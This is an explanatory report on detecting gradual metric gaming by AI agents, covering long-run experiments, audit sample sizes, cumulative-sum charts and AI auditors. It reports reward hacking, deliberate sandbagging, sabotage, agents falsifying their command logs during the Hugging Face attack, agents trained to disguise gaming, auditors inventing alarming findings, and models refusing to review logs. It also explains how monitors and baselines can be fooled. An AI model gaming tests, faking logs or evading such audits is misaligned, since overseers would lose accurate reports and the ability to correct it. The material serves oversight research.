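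One method adds a "post-period" to an experiment. For several months, one random group of users sees the old version of a page and another sees the new one. Then both groups see the same version, so any remaining difference in their behavior comes from what they learned earlier. The drawback is that researchers can't measure this learning until the treatment ends.

The other change gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the researchers show the new version to a fresh random sample of users who normally see the old one, and compare them with the group that has seen the new version all along. Both groups see the new version that day and differ only in what they saw before. The researchers call this a cookie-day experiment because Google identified users by browser cookies.

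Suppose the long-exposed users click 4 percent less than the newly exposed ones after one month, 6 percent less after two and 7 percent less after three. Each month adds half as much to the gap as the month before, so the carry-over factor for the learned response is 0.5 a month, and the response will level off at 8 percent.

Google's real curves had this general shape. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, with a common learning rate. This is rare field evidence of a second-order effect leveling off. Based on these findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the business.

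The account comes from the company's own staff, but they checked for errors and found that larger changes to the ads produced larger effects, while comparisons that should have shown no effect showed none. But an experiment that randomizes users can't detect how advertisers or publishers adapt. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook had the same limitation.

Users who leave can also distort the result. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns against averaging only over active users. If a change drives away a tenth of users and the rest click 5 percent more, average clicks per active user rise while total clicks fall by 5.5 percent.

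Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time, though its size often changes. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of extra ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

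On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, only about 15 percent of it will have appeared by the end of a seven-day test.

The exceptions matter most for metric gaming, because they often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, and the checks against clickbait had some of the largest effects. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Netflix's two-month comparison could not have found a reversal that slow, so reversals may seem rare partly because few companies wait long enough to see one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

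Even a two-year experiment may track only another proxy. Platforms usually measure long-run activity or revenue, and a product that people use compulsively would do well on both.

AI developers could borrow the design to test whether people who get used to a chatbot's flattery rate flattering answers higher. They could keep a random group of users on a less agreeable model for a year, then compare how that group and other users rate the same answers.

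### How many cases to audit

When no automatic measure of the true goal exists, people can check a random sample of the agent's work. The sample has to be surprisingly large. To detect a rise in the rate of gaming from p₁ to p₂, an auditor needs about this many cases in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms, whether apparent rises or falls, to 5 percent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

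| Rise in the rate of gaming | Cases to audit per period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.2% | 81,000 |

Reviewing 3,800 cases at ten minutes each would occupy four full-time auditors for a month. If the auditors notice only half of the gaming, they will see a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent instead of from 2 to 3 percent, and will need about 7,700 cases to detect it.

Auditors are especially likely to miss slow compounding if they compare each period with the one before. Suppose a problem affects 2 percent of cases at first and its rate grows by a tenth every month, which more than doubles it in eight months. A team that audits 3,800 cases a month has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting any single month's rise. If the team compares each month with the first instead, its chance of detecting the rise is more than 80 percent after five months, when the rate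 has reached 3.2 percent.

Random audits can also deter gaming. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show in a theoretical model that even rare audits can deter every type of agent. This requires that evidence survive attempts to conceal it, that agents cannot learn in advance which cases will be audited, and that the penalty in the agent's training objective be large enough. If agents can erase the evidence, penalties no longer deter every type, and stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden.

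Gans and Holden apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers they wanted, but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's grader did not perform. Some agents found ways to make the log of their commands show actions they had not taken. An auditor who relied on that log could have recorded a falling rate of misconduct while the real rate rose. The records therefore have to be kept where the agents can't write to them.

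### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, uses every reading since the start instead of comparing two periods:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the gap in round t lies above its normal level, in standard errors. Subtracting the allowance k each round keeps ordinary noise from building up. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good rounds from offsetting later bad ones. The chart signals when the running sum S reaches a chosen threshold.

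Suppose the gap grows by 0.2 standard errors a round, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. Ignoring noise, the chart develops like this:

| Round | Reading x | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

The chart signals in round 9, before any single reading has reached 2 standard errors. A rule that requires one reading of 3 standard errors would signal in round 15. This comparison slightly favors the chart, because without drift the chart gives a false alarm about once in 340 rounds, compared with once in 740 for the single-reading rule. Lowering the single-reading threshold to 2.75 standard errors makes the false-alarm rates about equal, and that rule then signals in round 14, still five rounds after the chart.

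The chart is slightly slower to catch a sudden change. If the gap jumps by 3 standard errors at once, the single-reading rule signals immediately and the chart signals one round later. Many of the coding agents that copied public answers produced jumps like this, so it makes sense to use both rules.

The chart also doesn't distinguish a growing gap from a stable one. A gap that rose to 1 standard error in the first round and never grew again would trigger the alarm in round 8, at almost the same time as the growing gap did. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual readings. The false-alarm rates hold only if errors are independent from round to round. If every reading uses the same flawed set of tests, the errors will tend to repeat and false alarms will be more common.

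*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, after an alarm, an AI agent can find when the gaming began by reading answers from successive saved versions of a model. In three successful cases, the agent sampled versions across the whole training run to find a suspicious pattern. It then picked one version from before the change and one from after it, and narrowed the interval between them. If the pattern persists once it appears, halving the interval each time would locate its start among 64 versions in six steps.

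In a fourth case, the agent compared only the first and last versions, which can show that gaming exists but not when it started. The three successes mostly involved repeated words or templates, which are easy to trace. A gradual decline in reasoning quality would be much harder to find this way.

### AI auditors

People cannot read every transcript, so developers increasingly have language models do it. Testing these auditors requires transcripts with reliable labels. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. It includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 1,014 runs that people confirmed to be harmless. It also includes many cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), most of which METR produced by instructing models to sandbag. METR's best AI monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the misbehavior when allowed to flag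 5 percent of harmless runs.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with some of the same models and several newer ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report apparently about the same study, states that GPT-5 caught 98 percent of the reward hacking and mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, only 40 percent of alerts would be real.

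These catch rates probably overstate how much reward hacking auditors would catch in everyday use. METR found its examples by looking for strange scores, searching for keywords and having models sort transcripts, and people then confirmed them. The collection leaves out any reward hacking too subtle for that search to find, so the catch rates don't count auditors' failures to detect it.

When misbehavior is rare, even an accurate auditor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of a company's 10,000 sessions are bad, and its auditor catches 95 percent of the bad sessions but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. The auditor would correctly flag 190 sessions and wrongly flag 490, so about 72 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

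| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 200 | 190 |
| Good | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

Only 190 of the 680 alerts, or 28 percent, are real. The 2 percent rate of bad sessions is realistic, since Zhang found severe overselling in about that share of public coding sessions. The rate in Transluce's own sessions was 0.1 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the few bad sessions the auditor misses. If the auditor flagged 1 percent of good sessions instead of 5, the share of alerts in the table that are real would rise from 28 to 66 percent.

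A company that wants only the overall rate doesn't have to review the alerts one by one. It can correct for the auditor's known errors:

rate of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The figures in the table give (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2 percent. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is but not yet suitable for tasks that require catching nearly every case.

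Two capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs under METR's original prompt. The investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, and they warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Kezendirane tested whether AI monitors can tell gaming from honest failure, using 60 runs of the order-matching task by a small Llama model. The table shows the main results:

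| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the prompt made the small model catch more gaming but also raise many more false alarms. The more capable Gemini model did better on the same input, though 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The two rules did best, which is unsurprising because they check for the same two actions that defined gaming in the experiment.

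These results don't show how a monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of gaming, so Kezendirane scripted 25 runs that raised the score in a way neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The rules flagged none of them, and neither did Gemini, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but treated them as unfinished work. The small Llama model, in its best setting, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest failures, but every one of its explanations described something that had not happened. All 25 gaming runs followed one script, so they amount to a single example, but they are still a good reason to test monitors on kinds of gaming their designers did not have in mind.

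Better instructions might help a judge a little. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions, using runs whose true outcomes were known. The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3 to 11.5 percent, a difference of three runs. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper suggests it was half.

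*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, points out that judges reading one run at a time miss problems that are visible only across many runs. Drift is by definition such a problem. For example, a support agent that sends slightly fewer fault reports each month may never produce a transcript that looks wrong.

Human auditors can catch problems that automated ones miss. In an Anthropic experiment with three models that sabotaged their work, an automated auditor identified only one. A human auditor found evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated system had scored as most concerning. The scores helped the auditor decide what to read but were not enough for a verdict.

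### From the current gap to the carry-over factor

Most of these methods measure the current gap or the current rate of gaming. In principle, a series of readings is enough to estimate the carry-over factor, r. If r and s in the recurrence are constant, each increase in the gap is r times the previous one. For example, if the gap grows from 2.00 to 3.80 to 5.42 points, the increases are 1.80 and 1.62, so r = 1.62/1.80 = 0.9.

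The estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the last reading were 0.2 points too high, the estimate would rise from 0.9 to 1.01. A longer series of readings helps, but r and s may change while it is being collected if developers replace the model or repair the grader.

Varying the history while holding the present constant is more reliable. The cookie-day experiment does this with users, and Vaid did something similar with agents by varying the records they read. A post-period also removes the source of new distortion, which amounts to setting s to zero. If researchers kept measuring during it, they could calculate the carry-over factor directly from how fast the difference faded.

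| Method | What it measures | Can it estimate the carry-over factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Current gap | Only from a long, precise series |
| Planted shortcuts | Current rate of taking them | Yes, if researchers vary the agent's memory at random |
| Long-running comparison groups | Learned response of users | Yes |
| Random audits | Current rate | Only from very large repeated samples |
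| Cumulative-sum chart | Whether the gap has stayed above normal | No |
| AI auditors | Current rate, after correction for errors | Only if their errors stay constant |

When an agent games a task, a company could pass the agent's notes and code to the next session in a random half of cases and start the other half from a clean copy. The difference in gaming between the two groups of later sessions would show how much gaming carries over through those files. The company would have to run this in a test environment, since it would knowingly be passing on bad work.

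### When the detector becomes a target

A detector stops being a held-out measure once developers train an agent to avoid its alarms. In the earlier example, the auditor catches 190 of 200 bad sessions. If training eliminates half of those 190 and teaches the agent to disguise the other half, the auditor will catch none, but 105 bad sessions will remain, including the ten it already missed. The problem will appear solved, though the number of bad sessions will have fallen by just under half. A second detector not used in training, or a random audit by people, would reveal the remaining bad sessions.

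Auditors can also game the metrics they are trained on. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models. When they rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, or for identifying a behavior they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. The training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the cases had nothing planted in them. The cases with nothing planted were needed to keep false alarms rare.

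Even without such training, a detector can become less effective as the agents change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The behavior a detector is meant to catch could therefore become more common from one model to the next while the number of alerts stays flat.

### When the baseline moves

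Teams can also easily hide slow change by accident. In the cumulative-sum example, suppose the team resets the normal level to the latest gap after each round. Every reading is then 0.2 standard errors above normal, which is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the running sum stays at zero however large the gap becomes. Teams do something like this whenever they compare a new release only with the previous one.

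Replacing the auditor also shifts the baseline. Apollo Research found that models differ systematically in how severely they judge the same coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be harsher, and Claude Sonnet and Opus more lenient. If a company switched to an auditor that flags 6 percent of good sessions instead of 5, but kept correcting for 5, its estimate of bad sessions would rise from 2 to 3.1 percent without any change in the agents. Detecting a change of about that size takes 3,800 audited cases per period.

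Background material can have a similar effect on auditors that question a model directly. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that reward-hacking scores rose when the auditor received sample transcripts from a benchmark on cheating. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of that rise, while a codebase lowered the scores.

A company can keep a fixed set of old transcripts, with labels that people have checked, to separate a change in the agent from a change in the auditor. Every new auditor reads this set first, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate can be compared with its predecessor's on the same cases. A fixed set of tasks allows the same comparison between agents. Outsiders can build a task set from public conversations. OpenAI found that replaying the openings of such conversations with a model predicts its real-world failure rates surprisingly well. Both kinds of set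 become outdated as people bring agents new kinds of work and agents find new ways to game it. A company that adds fresh cases should run the old and new sets side by side for several rounds before retiring the old one.
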